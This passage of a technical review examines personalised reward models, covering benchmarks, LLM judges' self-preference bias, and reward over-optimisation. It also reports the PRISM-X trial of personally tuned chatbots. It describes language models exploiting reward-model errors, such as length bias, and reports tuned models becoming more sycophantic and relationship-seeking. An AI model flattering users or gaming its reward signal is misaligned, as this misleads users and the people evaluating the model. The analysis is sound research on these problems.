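Later results are similar. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (July 2026) reports that training raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 53.7% to 73.3%, close to Gemini-3-Flash's average of about 75%. The model reads the competing responses and writes yes-or-no criteria aimed at their differences, and a second model applies those criteria. The training data were general rankings of responses, so the gain did not come from learning about individual people.

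In the same study, added expressiveness made some predictions worse. Showing the competing responses to two scalar reward models lowered their accuracy on Personalized RewardBench, from 64.7% to 60.6% for one and from 68.6% to 61.9% for the other, though it raised both models' accuracy on UltraFeedback. An evaluator that sees the competing responses could score each response without using the others, but a model that learned to score one response at a time may handle the extra text poorly.

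*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (September 2026) compared a ranker designed for personalisation with four released general reward models by having each choose the best of 64 responses. The ranker's choices had the most word overlap with the reference text on all nine datasets, by 0.010 to 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1. Word overlap is a crude measure of what a person would prefer, but the result suggests that general reward models miss some differences between people that a specialised model can learn.

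### General and person-specific questions

In *PersonaFeedback*, Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give the model a description of the person. They expanded 20 real profiles into a large set of invented ones and used 200 of those in the benchmark. Its 8,298 pairs of responses answer either general questions or questions written for a particular persona. Nine people judged which response was more helpful and suited the persona better. The easy pairs contrast a well-suited response with a generic or unsuitable one. The evaluators agreed more on the medium pairs than on the hard ones.

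The table shows pair accuracy in per cent for two reward models and one chat model.

| Model | Questions | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (reward model) | General | 88.1 | 85.2 | 69.7 | 82.3 |
| | Person-specific | 85.2 | 75.9 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B (reward model) | General | 82.9 | 75.3 | 54.7 | 72.9 |
| | Person-specific | 54.2 | 62.6 | 55.7 | 57.9 |
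| GPT-4.1 (chat model) | General | 89.0 | 85.7 | 71.1 | 83.2 |
| | Person-specific | 90.6 | 76.5 | 69.1 | 77.2 |

Tao and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle with person-specific questions. The averages overstate the gap because a larger share of the person-specific pairs are hard. If both sets had the same mix of difficulty, INF-ORM's gap would shrink from 6.2 points to 4.0. GPT-4.1 has almost the same gap, so most of it is not particular to reward models.

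The reward models fall behind GPT-4.1 most clearly on the easy person-specific pairs, where ArmoRM is barely better than chance. They may be scoring the generic response higher because their training rewarded general quality. INF-ORM does as well as GPT-4.1 on the hard pairs.

An explicit description helped the language models, but retrieving fragments of the person's history worked about as well as providing no information. This agrees with the finding on Personalized RewardBench that raw history is hard to use. *PersEvalBench* (2026), from October, found the same difficulty in newer tests. Five language models remained unreliable judges of personalisation even with a user's full history, while humans did much better. The models often detected a flaw in responses that ignored the history, but misclassified it as too much personalisation.

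PersonaFeedback's labels record what nine people think would suit an invented person, and Tao and colleagues dropped pairs on which the nine agreed too little. A model could therefore score well by learning common expectations about groups such as nurses or students, without predicting what any individual nurse or student prefers.

Scores for released models can also reflect mistakes in running them. RM-Mistral-7B averaged 77.4% on PersonaFeedback but 50.0% on RMGAP, which is the score expected from guessing. The tests differ, but a faulty run on RMGAP seems more likely than the model being completely unable to use the prompt.

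### Whether model-written tests favour related models

Language models wrote the responses in all three benchmarks, and in RMGAP they wrote the preferences too. This could give related models an unfair advantage, because language models tend to favour their own text.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from physicians and ranked all eight answers to each without being told who wrote them. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by 1.22 places on average. The bias appeared both with and without a scoring rubric.

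Objective criteria do not remove self-preference bias. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested judges on criteria that a program can check. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a response that failed a criterion if the response was their own. The bias was strongest in direct comparisons between two responses, and using a panel of judges reduced but did not eliminate it. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no such bias under a rubric, but tested only one model from each of two families.

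*Preference Leakage* (2025) describes how a model may also favour text from systems trained on the output of related models. Either bias raises a benchmark score only if the favoured text is more often the right answer. In Personalized RewardBench, the same model wrote both answers to each question. The main text names Gemini-3-Flash, the top scorer, as the writer, although an appendix mentions Qwen2.5-32B for "benchmark generation". A preference for Gemini's style would not help a judge choose between two answers by Gemini. In RMGAP, any preference that ignores the prompt gives a pair accuracy of 50%. Simple self-preference therefore probably does not explain the best scores on either benchmark.

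Related models could still have similar preferences about which response suits a given request. DeepSeek-V3.2 helped select RMGAP's items by rating how clearly each prompt pointed to its intended response. Although this role might have given it an advantage in the test, it ranked the intended response first only 47% of the time. Its earlier ratings are weak evidence that the prompts have one clear best answer, because it was given the intended response when it rated them. Zhou and Li manually checked a fifth of the items but report no human accuracy, so RMGAP's noise ceiling is unknown and some of the models' errors may be due to faulty labels.

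Current models do less well when measured against human ratings. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), reward models trained to predict people's ratings of personalised responses reached a rank correlation of about 0.3 with those ratings, about the same as strong language models such as GPT-5.4 achieved. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, that corresponds to ranking about 60% of randomly chosen pairs correctly. Trained annotators agreed only moderately with one another, so inconsistency and differences of taste probably account for part of the shortfall.

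## Whether better prediction yields a better language model

A more accurate preference model does not necessarily produce a better language model. Held-out accuracy measures how well the preference model predicts preferences only among the responses in the test set. Training moves the language model towards other responses, including ones that the preference model overrates. Best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n responses and the preference model picks one, also favours overrated responses.

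### How selection magnifies errors

Suppose 99% of the responses to a prompt vary evenly in quality from 0 to 10, and the other 1% are worthless, with a quality of 0. A preference model gives every worthless response a score of 11 and scores all the others 0.11 points too low. Its errors average out to about zero, and it ranks 98% of random pairs correctly. But best-of-n selection returns a worthless response whenever the n responses include one.

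| Responses to choose from | Chance of a worthless choice | Average quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 4.95 |
| 10 | 10% | 8.2 |
| 100 | 63% | 3.6 |
| 500 | 99% | 0.1 |

The score of the chosen response keeps rising with n, while its quality peaks at about ten responses and then collapses.

More ordinary errors do much less harm. Suppose quality follows a normal distribution and every score has a normally distributed error half as large as the spread in quality. This model ranks only 85% of pairs correctly. But the response it scores highest out of 1,000 is on average 2.9 standard deviations better than a typical response, and that response's score is too high by only 0.7 standard deviations. Both figures grow roughly as √(ln n), where n is the number of responses, so choosing from more responses always helps. The model with 85% accuracy is far better than the one with 98% for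 choosing among 500 responses.

If extra expressiveness doubled the normal errors, pair accuracy would fall to 75%. The highest-scoring of 1,000 responses would then be 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical one, and half of its apparent improvement would be overestimation.

A reward model can also become less accurate during training. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates this with a system that chooses points in a square instead of writing text. A small reward model ranked points accurately in the region where the system started. As training moved the system elsewhere, the reward model's accuracy fell quickly, and the true reward rose and then declined. Retraining the reward model with weights that corrected for the system's new behaviour let the system get close to the best possible reward in three rounds.

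### How much improvement the data can support

Less preference data means larger errors, so it should also mean less optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit for a simple case. The true rewards of responses are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a share p of all responses is relevant to any given prompt, and the developer has M comparisons. The average improvement in true reward is at most

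σ × √( 2 × min( KL, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

where KL measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point.

The KL part of the limit holds because a language model that has moved only a little cannot concentrate on the best responses. The data part holds because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so the developer can do no better than find the best of those 2pM. Once KL exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), moving further cannot raise the limit but can still lead the language model to exploit errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting KL grow only as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data.

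The data part of the limit grows slowly with the number of comparisons. If 1% of responses are relevant, it is 3.3σ with 10,000 comparisons and 4.5σ with a million. The limit applies however the developer fits the preference model, so a general preference model cannot raise it where a single ranking holds.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of true preferences. They trained much smaller scalar reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among n responses to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. The highest true reward each model reached at any n grew roughly in line with √(ln M). The fit explained 97% to 99% of the variation with error-free labels and about 95% to 96% when a third of the labels were wrong.

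The exact shape is less certain, because ln M without the square root fit almost as well for the smallest reward model, and slightly better when its labels were noisy. Larger datasets also covered more prompts, which may explain part of the gain. A developer would find it hard to stop at the best n, since finding it requires the true reward. All the reward models were scalar, and the study trained no language models on their scores.

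### When higher accuracy made little difference

*RewardBench 2* (2025) compares reward models' benchmark scores with the results of training language models with them by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The weakest reward models produced worse language models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good ones. Mismatches between the two models mattered more, and performance dropped significantly when the reward model started from a different base model than the language model or had learned from different kinds of prompt.

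Pair accuracy may predict so little because it counts all errors equally. If a reward model misranks two responses that the language model almost never writes, the error hardly affects training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that some errors are harmless to training and others help it. Its alternative accuracy measures account for the harm each error does and usually correlate better with the trained model's performance, though the correlation can still be weak.

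### Guiding a language model for each rater

Fine-tuning a separate language model for every user would be expensive. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, instead tested reward-guided decoding, which leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each step, the method takes the likeliest next tokens and picks the one with the highest value of

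log probability + λ × reward for this rater

where λ controls the reward model's influence.

They compared several rater-specific methods with pooled ones on Reddit summaries, PRISM and a new dataset of paper titles, testing every method on raters absent from the main training data. Besides pair accuracy, they measured "policy accuracy", the share of held-out pairs in which the combined score ranks the preferred response higher. Like pair accuracy, it is measured on fixed responses rather than on text the guided model writes. The table shows the Reddit summary results, in per cent, for language models with 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters.

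| Preference model | Its pair accuracy | Policy accuracy, 135M | Policy accuracy, 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LoRe* | 82.6 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Small network for each rater | 76.8 | 50.0 | 55.1 |
| Pooled | 73.7 | 58.8 | 60.3 |
| Latent variable | 68.7 | 59.8 | 60.7 |
| Weighted features (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 65.3 | 46.7 | 49.7 |
| No reward model | | 62.0 | 64.6 |

Rezk and colleagues summarise the link between pair accuracy and policy accuracy with Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of pairs of methods that both accuracies put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if half the pairs are in the same order, and −1 if the rankings are opposite.

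On the summaries, tau was between 0.08 and 0.31, depending on the size of the language model. A developer who chose the more accurate of two preference models would get the higher policy accuracy 54% to 66% of the time, only somewhat better than the 50% expected by chance.

The estimate is rough. Only eight methods have both scores, and tau for two unrelated rankings of eight methods would typically be about 0.3 from zero by chance. *LoRe* also accounts for most of the positive correlation. Without *LoRe*, tau is about zero when calculated from the average scores for the smallest language model.

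The comparison with using no reward model may also be unfair. According to the paper's formulas, the unguided score is a per-token average while the guided score is a sum, so only the guided score penalises longer responses.

On PRISM, tau was 0.17 to 0.29, but each of the 139 test raters contributed a single pair, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The pooled reward model was right on 77.9% of these pairs but 64.5% of the full test set.

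### From ranking titles to writing them

In the test of generated text on the paper-title dataset, the language model writes a title for a researcher's abstract, and the score is the generated title's word overlap with the one the researcher chose. With a language model of 7 billion parameters, the score was 46.0 out of 100 under guidance from either the pooled reward model or *LoRe*, although the pooled model's pair accuracy was 85% and *LoRe*'s was 66%. Without guidance, the score was 45.5.

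*LoRe*, the pooled model and one of the methods with a network for each rater had nearly identical overlap scores at every language-model size. The guided models probably wrote almost the same titles with any of these reward models, in which case the test is weak evidence of what stronger guidance would do. Pair accuracy on this dataset is also a poor measure of personal taste, because the rejected title in each pair belongs to a different paper on a similar subject, and a model can often identify it without knowing anything about the author.

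The pooled reward model scored the titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.9% of the time, but the gain in overlap was small. Using one reward model both to steer text and to evaluate it is therefore misleading. Adding eight of the researcher's past examples to the prompt, chosen for their similarity to the new abstract, raised the overlap to 48.9, higher than with any reward model.

The study cannot separate errors in the preference models from problems with the decoding method. Most of the reward models learned from complete responses, but guided decoding uses them to score unfinished ones. One baseline was designed to score individual tokens and did no better, which suggests that unfinished text is not the only problem. Rezk and colleagues also adapted the method from Shenfeld and colleagues to score single responses, and trained *LoRe* without the ready-made reward model that its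 developers used on harder datasets. The results do not show what would happen if developers trained a language model on these rewards.

### Choosing among finished responses

A rater-specific model did better than a pooled one in best-of-n selection, which avoids the problem of unfinished text. Barreto and colleagues collected 40 responses to each test prompt, 20 from each of two Gemma 2 models. They adapted their reward-feature model to each of 500 new simulated raters, using 30 examples per rater. They then compared the response it scored highest among n with the one a pooled model scored highest, using the rater's true scoring rule to determine which was better.

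The reward-feature model won more often than the pooled model at every n tested, and its share of wins grew with n. The responses came from different language models than the responses in the training data, so the advantage held despite some change in the kind of text.

The share of wins grows partly because the two models must tie when there is only one response to choose from, and ties become rarer as n increases. The growth therefore does not prove that the chosen responses kept improving. Selection from 40 responses is also fairly mild. By the standard formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, it corresponds to a KL divergence of 2.7, compared with 8.0 for selection from 8,192. As in the accuracy tests, the raters' perfectly consistent tastes suit a model that weights features.

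The personalised ranker from *Rethinking Personalized Generation* chooses from larger pools. It is factorised, with a frozen language model that reads the request, the user's profile and each response, and a small network that turns the model's internal states into a score. The ranker learns to predict how much a response overlaps with text the user wrote, and overlap is also the measure of success. The table compares the ranker with rater-specific models on explanations of why a product or place suits someone. Each method chose from 64 responses, and the scores run from 0 to 1.

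| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised ranker | 0.264 | 0.191 | 0.169 |
| GPO (group preference optimisation) | 0.269 | 0.196 | 0.174 |
| Latent variable | 0.263 | 0.192 | 0.170 |
| Prototype mixture | 0.260 | 0.190 | 0.161 |
| Weighted features (Shenfeld and colleagues) | 0.260 | 0.179 | 0.153 |
| *LoRe* | 0.250 | 0.180 | 0.154 |
| *SynthesizeMe!* | 0.196 | 0.169 | 0.138 |

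The rater-specific models received comparisons from up to eight of each user's earlier reviews, labelled by overlap, while the ranker received only the profile. The latent-variable model performed as well as the ranker, and GPO performed slightly better.

Knowing who the rater was added almost nothing to any of these scores. Replacing each user's parameters or examples with another user's changed the overlap by at most 0.0008 for every trained method. The language model had already read the user's profile when it wrote the 64 responses, so a selector may have had little personal taste left to detect. The differences in the table therefore reflect how well each method predicts overlap more than the value of distinguishing raters.

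The same study shows that selecting responses with a preference model can make the results worse when the model favors the wrong qualities. For paper titles, increasing the pool from 1 to 64 responses lowered the overlap of one general reward model's choices by 0.038. For long answers to questions, none of the four general reward models produced better results with 64 responses to choose from than with only one.

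### Training with a general preference model

Zhang and colleagues trained language models on scores from general preference models. Their method, general preference optimisation, is unrelated to the GPO in the table above. In each round, the language model writes several responses to a prompt, and the preference model scores each against the whole set. Training then raises or lowers the log probability of each response in proportion to its average score.

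Because the method uses averages, its handling of a cycle depends on how often the language model writes each response. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A by equal margins, and the model writes all three equally often, each response's average is zero and nothing changes. If the model writes A more often, C has the highest average and becomes more likely. The aim is a mix of responses that no alternative beats on average. Zhang and colleagues give a convergence guarantee for the average over many rounds, but their experiments ran for only three rounds.

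They started from Llama 3 8B and used AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares responses with those of a baseline model. The table gives results after the third round, with GPT-4-turbo as both judge and baseline. The length-controlled win rate is an estimate of the win rate with the effect of response length removed.

| Preference model | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Response length (start = 1) |
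|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.3% | 23.1% | 1.00 |
| Bradley-Terry, 2B | 44.2% | 42.2% | 1.10 |
| General, 2B | 48.3% | 37.7% | 1.32 |
| Bradley-Terry, 8B | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1.01 |
| General, 8B | 41.5% | 39.0% | 1.66 |

The study has 12 such comparisons, covering two sizes of preference model, three rounds and two training methods. In all 12, the general preference model led to a higher win rate, by 0.7 to 4.9 points, but also to longer responses. The length-controlled win rate was lower in ten of them.

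The win rates changed a lot with a different evaluator. For the language model trained with the smaller general preference model, the win rate rose from 48.3% to 74.8% when GPT-4o-mini was the judge, though the baseline responses may also have differed. Language models trained with the general preference model still had the higher win rate in all 12 comparisons, but the lower length-controlled win rate in eight of them.

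On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers out of ten, the larger general preference model did worse than Bradley-Terry in all six comparisons. After three rounds of general preference optimisation, its language model scored 7.54, down from 8.03 before training, while the Bradley-Terry version scored 8.26. Responses grew by more than half in the final round alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their model better captures the value of comprehensive answers. That could be right, since longer answers are sometimes better, but the lower score in this single training run looks like the result of a language model exploiting a preference for length.

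Normalising for length during training nearly removed the difference. After one round with the smaller preference models, the length-controlled win rates were 45.6% for the general model and 45.5% for Bradley-Terry.

Better prediction helped somewhat among the scalar models. The larger Bradley-Terry model, which was much more accurate on RewardBench than the smaller one, led to a higher length-controlled win rate in five of six comparisons, by up to 3.8 points. The larger model also came from the same family as the language model, and *RewardBench 2* suggests that this is an advantage in itself.

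### No comparison at equal accuracy

None of these studies trains language models against a scalar and a general preference model of equal held-out accuracy. Zhang and colleagues come closest, but their general models were more accurate on RewardBench at both model sizes. The claim that richer preference models are easier to exploit therefore rests on theory, chiefly Formenti and colleagues' argument that the largest error grows when a model learns each pair separately.

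The longer responses and the drop on MT-Bench are consistent with that claim, but larger scores from the general preference model could also explain them. Larger scores would weaken the KL penalty and let the language model trained on them move further from the reference model. A Bradley-Terry model with larger scores might have caused the same problems.

A fair test would match the two preference models on held-out accuracy and the two language models on KL divergence from the reference model, then have judges not used in training compare the language models' outputs. If the general preference model still produced the worse language model, the likely cause would be a few large errors that barely affect pairwise accuracy.

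## A blinded trial with the raters who supplied the data

None of the studies of trained language models described so far asked the people behind the preference data whether they liked the result. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, did ask them. In September 2025, about two years after PRISM's 1,500 participants had scored chatbot responses, 530 of them, born in 52 countries, returned to compare four language models without knowing which was which:

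- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already tuned on general preference data
- a prompted model, which read a description of the participant before each conversation
- a pooled model, which the researchers made by training the generic model further on all PRISM comparisons with DPO
- a rater-specific model, which they trained on the same comparisons with personalised DPO

The pooled and rater-specific models share a base model, data and training settings, so comparing them tests whether distinguishing between raters helps. Both training methods assume that each rater has a single ranking, so the trial does not test whether allowing cyclic preferences helps.

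### How personalised DPO works

DPO treats the language model as its own reward model. The reward of a response is

β × ln(its probability under the trained model / its probability under the original model)

Training minimises the Bradley-Terry log loss on these rewards, which makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones.

Personalised DPO, which Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024) introduced in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, also gives each rater an embedding. In the trial, this consisted of ten "soft tokens", learned vectors that the language model reads before the prompt as if they were words. The method builds every rater's embedding from a shared bank of K components, V₁ to V_K:

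e = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w_KV_K

Only the weights w are specific to each rater. Kirk and colleagues used ten components, so each rater had ten weights. This Llama model represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, so an unrestricted ten-token embedding would have needed 40,960 numbers per rater.

The loss for each comparison has two terms:

−α ln σ(d_rater) − (1 − α) ln σ(d_generic)

Here σ is the logistic function and d is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The model computes d_rater with the rater's own embedding and d_generic with a generic embedding shared by all raters. Kirk and colleagues set α to 0.5, which weights the terms equally. If raters split evenly between two responses, the generic term cannot average less than 0.69, but the rater-specific term can approach zero if the embeddings capture who prefers which. If all raters agree, both terms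 can approach zero, so the individual embeddings give no advantage.

With ten shared components, the method falls between a pooled model and separate ones, like the weighted-feature models. But here the weights change the language model's input, so their effect on the reward need not be a simple sum.

### Large gains from tuning, small gains from individual tuning

Each participant held one set of conversations on each of four topics. For each topic, they wrote an opening prompt, saw all four models' responses side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes, ranked them, and rated each from 0 to 100. The models appeared in random positions under labels such as "Model A" and were instructed to keep responses to about 50 words.

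The table compares every pair of models, with 95% intervals in brackets. Some of the intervals were calculated from the published standard errors. The second column shows how many times as likely participants were to pick the first model's opening response as they were to pick the second's.

| Models compared | Opening choice | First ranked above second | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater-specific vs generic | 1.46 (1.30 to 1.65) | 59% (57 to 60) | +5.8 (4.5 to 7.1) |
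| Pooled vs generic | 1.31 (1.16 to 1.48) | 58% (56 to 60) | +4.3 (3.0 to 5.7) |
| Prompted vs generic | 0.80 (0.70 to 0.92) | 43% (41 to 45) | −3.6 (−4.9 to −2.3) |
| Rater-specific vs prompted | 1.83 (1.61 to 2.08) | 65% (63 to 67) | +9.4 (8.1 to 10.7) |
| Pooled vs prompted | 1.63 (1.42 to 1.87) | 64% (62 to 66) | +7.9 (6.6 to 9.3) |
| Rater-specific vs pooled | 1.12 (1.00 to 1.25) | 51% (49 to 53) | +1.5 (0.1 to 2.8) |

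Both tuned models clearly beat the generic and prompted ones. The pooled model improved on the generic model's ratings by three quarters as much as the rater-specific model did. Participants also bid on weekly subscriptions, offering 43 cents more for the rater-specific model and 33 cents more for the pooled model than for the generic one.

The rater-specific model's small lead over the pooled model also depends on how the analysis handles technical failures. Participants sometimes saw an error message instead of a response, most often from the pooled model, and an error on the first turn lowered a rating by about 56 points. The main analysis adjusts for these errors. Dropping every trial that contained an error instead reduces the lead in ratings from 1.5 points to 0.7, and dropping every participant who saw one reduces it to 0.4. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The lead in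 opening choices barely changes.

The prompted model's poor result is weaker evidence against prompting than it seems. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a prompted model with 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, and to a prompt containing either demographic details alone or a fuller profile that GPT-4o had written from their PRISM data. The type of prompt made little difference. The published regressions imply that participants rated the smaller prompted model about one point below the generic model and the larger one about seven points below, so most of the deficit came from the larger model rather than from adding personal information. Kirk and colleagues also caution that prompting probably works better with frontier models.

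### Results by topic

Three of the topics came from PRISM: a free choice, the participant's values, and something controversial. The fourth, emotional wellbeing, was not in the training data. The table shows the difference in rating on each topic, calculated from the published regression. Each figure has a 95% interval of about ±2.6 points.

| Models compared | Free choice | Values | Controversy | Emotional wellbeing |
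|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater-specific vs generic | +3.7 | +6.7 | +7.5 | +5.3 |
| Pooled vs generic | +4.0 | +4.9 | +4.7 | +3.7 |
| Prompted vs generic | −4.3 | −4.9 | −3.1 | −2.2 |
| Rater-specific vs prompted | +8.0 | +11.6 | +10.6 | +7.4 |
| Pooled vs prompted | +8.2 | +9.8 | +7.9 | +5.9 |
| Rater-specific vs pooled | −0.3 | +1.8 | +2.7 | +1.6 |

Both tuned models kept their advantage on emotional wellbeing, so what they had learned carried over to a new subject. The rater-specific model's lead over the pooled one was largest on controversial topics, where people might be expected to differ most, but the variation between topics was small enough to be due to chance.

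### Longer and more sycophantic responses

Over a whole conversation, the tuned models wrote about 297 characters more than the other two. Length strongly predicted preference, with each extra 100 characters in an opening response multiplying the odds that a participant picked it by 1.57. Adjusting for length cuts the rater-specific model's advantage over the generic model from 5.8 rating points to 3.3, and the pooled model's from 4.3 to 2.5. In the final rankings, the same adjustment makes the two tuned models' advantages over the generic model identical.

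Kirk and colleagues see the rater-specific model's remaining advantage as a sign that individual tuning does more than lengthen responses. But the pooled model also keeps an advantage in ratings and rankings, so individual tuning may not be the cause. The adjustment is also imperfect, because people may talk longer to a model they already like, and some longer responses are more useful.

GPT-5.4 scored each conversation for several traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Tuning raised sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) by 0.50 points, relationship-seeking (presenting itself as a friend or claiming shared experiences) by 0.63, and specificity by 0.46. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of each trait, even after adjustment for length.

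Together, these associations suggest a rough account of why people preferred the tuned models, which scored about 7 points higher on average than the other two. If each association were causal, specificity would explain about 2.2 of those points, length 1.9, sycophancy 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7. More specific answers are probably a real improvement, but sycophancy may harm users over time even if they rate it highly in a short conversation. The trial measured only immediate preferences, so it cannot show whether the tuned models serve people better in the long run.

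### Why individual tuning added so little

The participants' preferences may have changed since 2023, as the share who used a language model daily rose from 5% to 32% over the two years. But when Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences, and fewer than half made any edits. This is evidence against a large change. However, people may readily endorse their own words, and their choices between particular responses can shift even if their general principles stay the same.

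Noise in the participants' judgements cannot explain much of it either. Kirk and colleagues converted each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the same person gave directly. Kendall's tau averaged 0.57, which means that about 79% of pairs were in the same order both times, ignoring ties. Under the simple noise model used for the noise ceiling, inconsistency of this size shrinks a lead by about a quarter, so removing it would barely raise the rater-specific model's 51% win rate over the pooled model. The real noise may be larger, because people gave the two judgements minutes apart and could have repeated the same mistake.

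Another possibility, which Kirk and colleagues raise, is that when someone returns to the same subjects in the same style, their prompts already give a pooled model clues about what they will like. If this were the main reason, individual tuning should help more on emotional wellbeing, where the pooled model could not have learned such clues. Its lead there was 1.6 points, about the same as its average over all topics, but the interval is too wide to show whether this explanation is right.

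The trial's design cannot distinguish between the remaining explanations. PRISM participants had supplied an average of 46 ratings across five conversations, which may be too few to learn a person's tastes. Ten weights per rater may be too restrictive, or training may have made little use of them, as happened with some latent-variable models. People may also want much the same things from a chatbot. Participants wrote their own prompts, so the trial did not measure how often two people would disagree about the same responses.

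A fifth model with another participant's embedding would have been a useful control. If people liked it as much as their own model, the embeddings would contain little useful information about them, and their own model's small lead over the pooled model would need another explanation. If they liked it much less, the embeddings would be capturing real differences in taste. Varying the number of comparisons per rater and the number of shared components would then show whether the data or the architecture was limiting performance.

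*Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs* found a similarly small margin on PRISM data with a different method, shifting a language model's internal states instead of retraining it. Shifts fitted to individual users predicted preferences best, but their lead over a single shared shift was within sampling error for a sample of 197.

All the participants in the trial had supplied training data, so the trial measures how well the method generalises to new prompts for raters it has already seen. A new rater would have no weights, so the method would fall back on the generic embedding. In one of Li, Lipton and Leqi's experiments, a version with five shared components reached 91% accuracy for the top raters in the training data but only 55% with the generic embedding intended for new users.

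### Simulated participants

Kirk and colleagues repeated the trial with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on the person's demographics, values and stated preferences. In one version, GPT-4o ranked the four models after reading the participant's actual conversations. In the other, it first held its own conversations on the same topics. The table compares both versions with the human participants. For humans, the first two rows compare each person's ratings with their own ranking.

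| | GPT-4o reading human conversations | GPT-4o holding its own | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same top model as the participant | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |
| Kendall's tau with the participant's ranking | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Ranked the first-listed model best | 33.8% | 44.9% | 24.1% |
| Ranked the last-listed model best | 15.0% | 7.2% | 28.6% |

On average, the simulated participants ranked the models much as the humans did. Their estimated strengths for the four models correlated at 0.98 or more with the human estimates, although a high correlation is easy to get with only four models. In the version where the simulated participants read human conversations, the pooled model ranked slightly ahead of the rater-specific one, the reverse of the humans' order.

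The simulation was much worse at predicting individuals. After holding its own conversations, GPT-4o matched the participant's favourite model in about a third of trials. A simulator that always named the rater-specific model would have done about as well, because participants ranked that model first about as often. GPT-4o was also strongly biased towards whichever model came first in its input.

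In the simulated conversations, GPT-4o flattered the chatbots more than people did, wrote in a polished style and varied less from one simulated user to the next. It favoured general policy debates such as universal basic income, whereas people also raised abortion, immigration and recent news. The models under test were in turn more sycophantic and opinionated with simulated users than with real ones.

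Studies that use role-playing language models as raters can therefore probably detect large differences in average quality, but they are weak evidence that a method has learned individual tastes. Their results may also favour a method that responds to the stated profile, because the simulator has no other information about the person. Barreto et al. and Zollo et al. avoid this problem by constructing raters whose preferences are fixed exactly by a rule.

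GPT-4o dates from 2024, and better simulators may be possible. *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026) found that small language models fine-tuned to imitate real customers produced realistic conversations, while prompting GPT-4o-mini, a larger model, produced very unrealistic ones. But a realistic conversation does not guarantee accurate preferences, and *Back in Style* (2026) cites evidence that tests with simulated users can misrepresent real-world performance, especially for diverse populations.

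### Human ratings of personalised responses

*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* also compares human and automated judgements, but its human judges were three outside annotators rather than the users themselves. Language models extracted facts about users from real chatbot conversations, and the annotators chose which facts were relevant to each new prompt. Five language models then answered each prompt with and without those facts, and the annotators said which answer they preferred in light of each fact.

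In 54.6% of cases, the annotators judged the personalised response no better than the generic one. Their average rating was 3.18 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means no preference. Language models acting as judges gave higher average ratings, from 3.41 to 4.02. Some of them gave higher scores to responses that merely mentioned a fact about the user, but these mentions made no difference to the human annotators.

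Choosing what to personalise was also difficult. The annotators judged about 20% of the facts to be relevant to a given prompt, while language models selected 40% to 60%. A system that puts everything it knows about a person into the prompt may therefore distract the model with details that should not affect the answer.

The trained reward models correlated at about 0.3 with human ratings, while the annotators' ratings correlated at only 0.325 with one another. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, one annotator would correlate at about 0.4 with the average of the other two, and a perfect model of what the three have in common would correlate at about 0.77 with the average of all three. The reward models were therefore not far behind a single annotator, but well below the perfect model. Even a perfect score would show only that a model could predict what these annotators thought would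 suit someone else.
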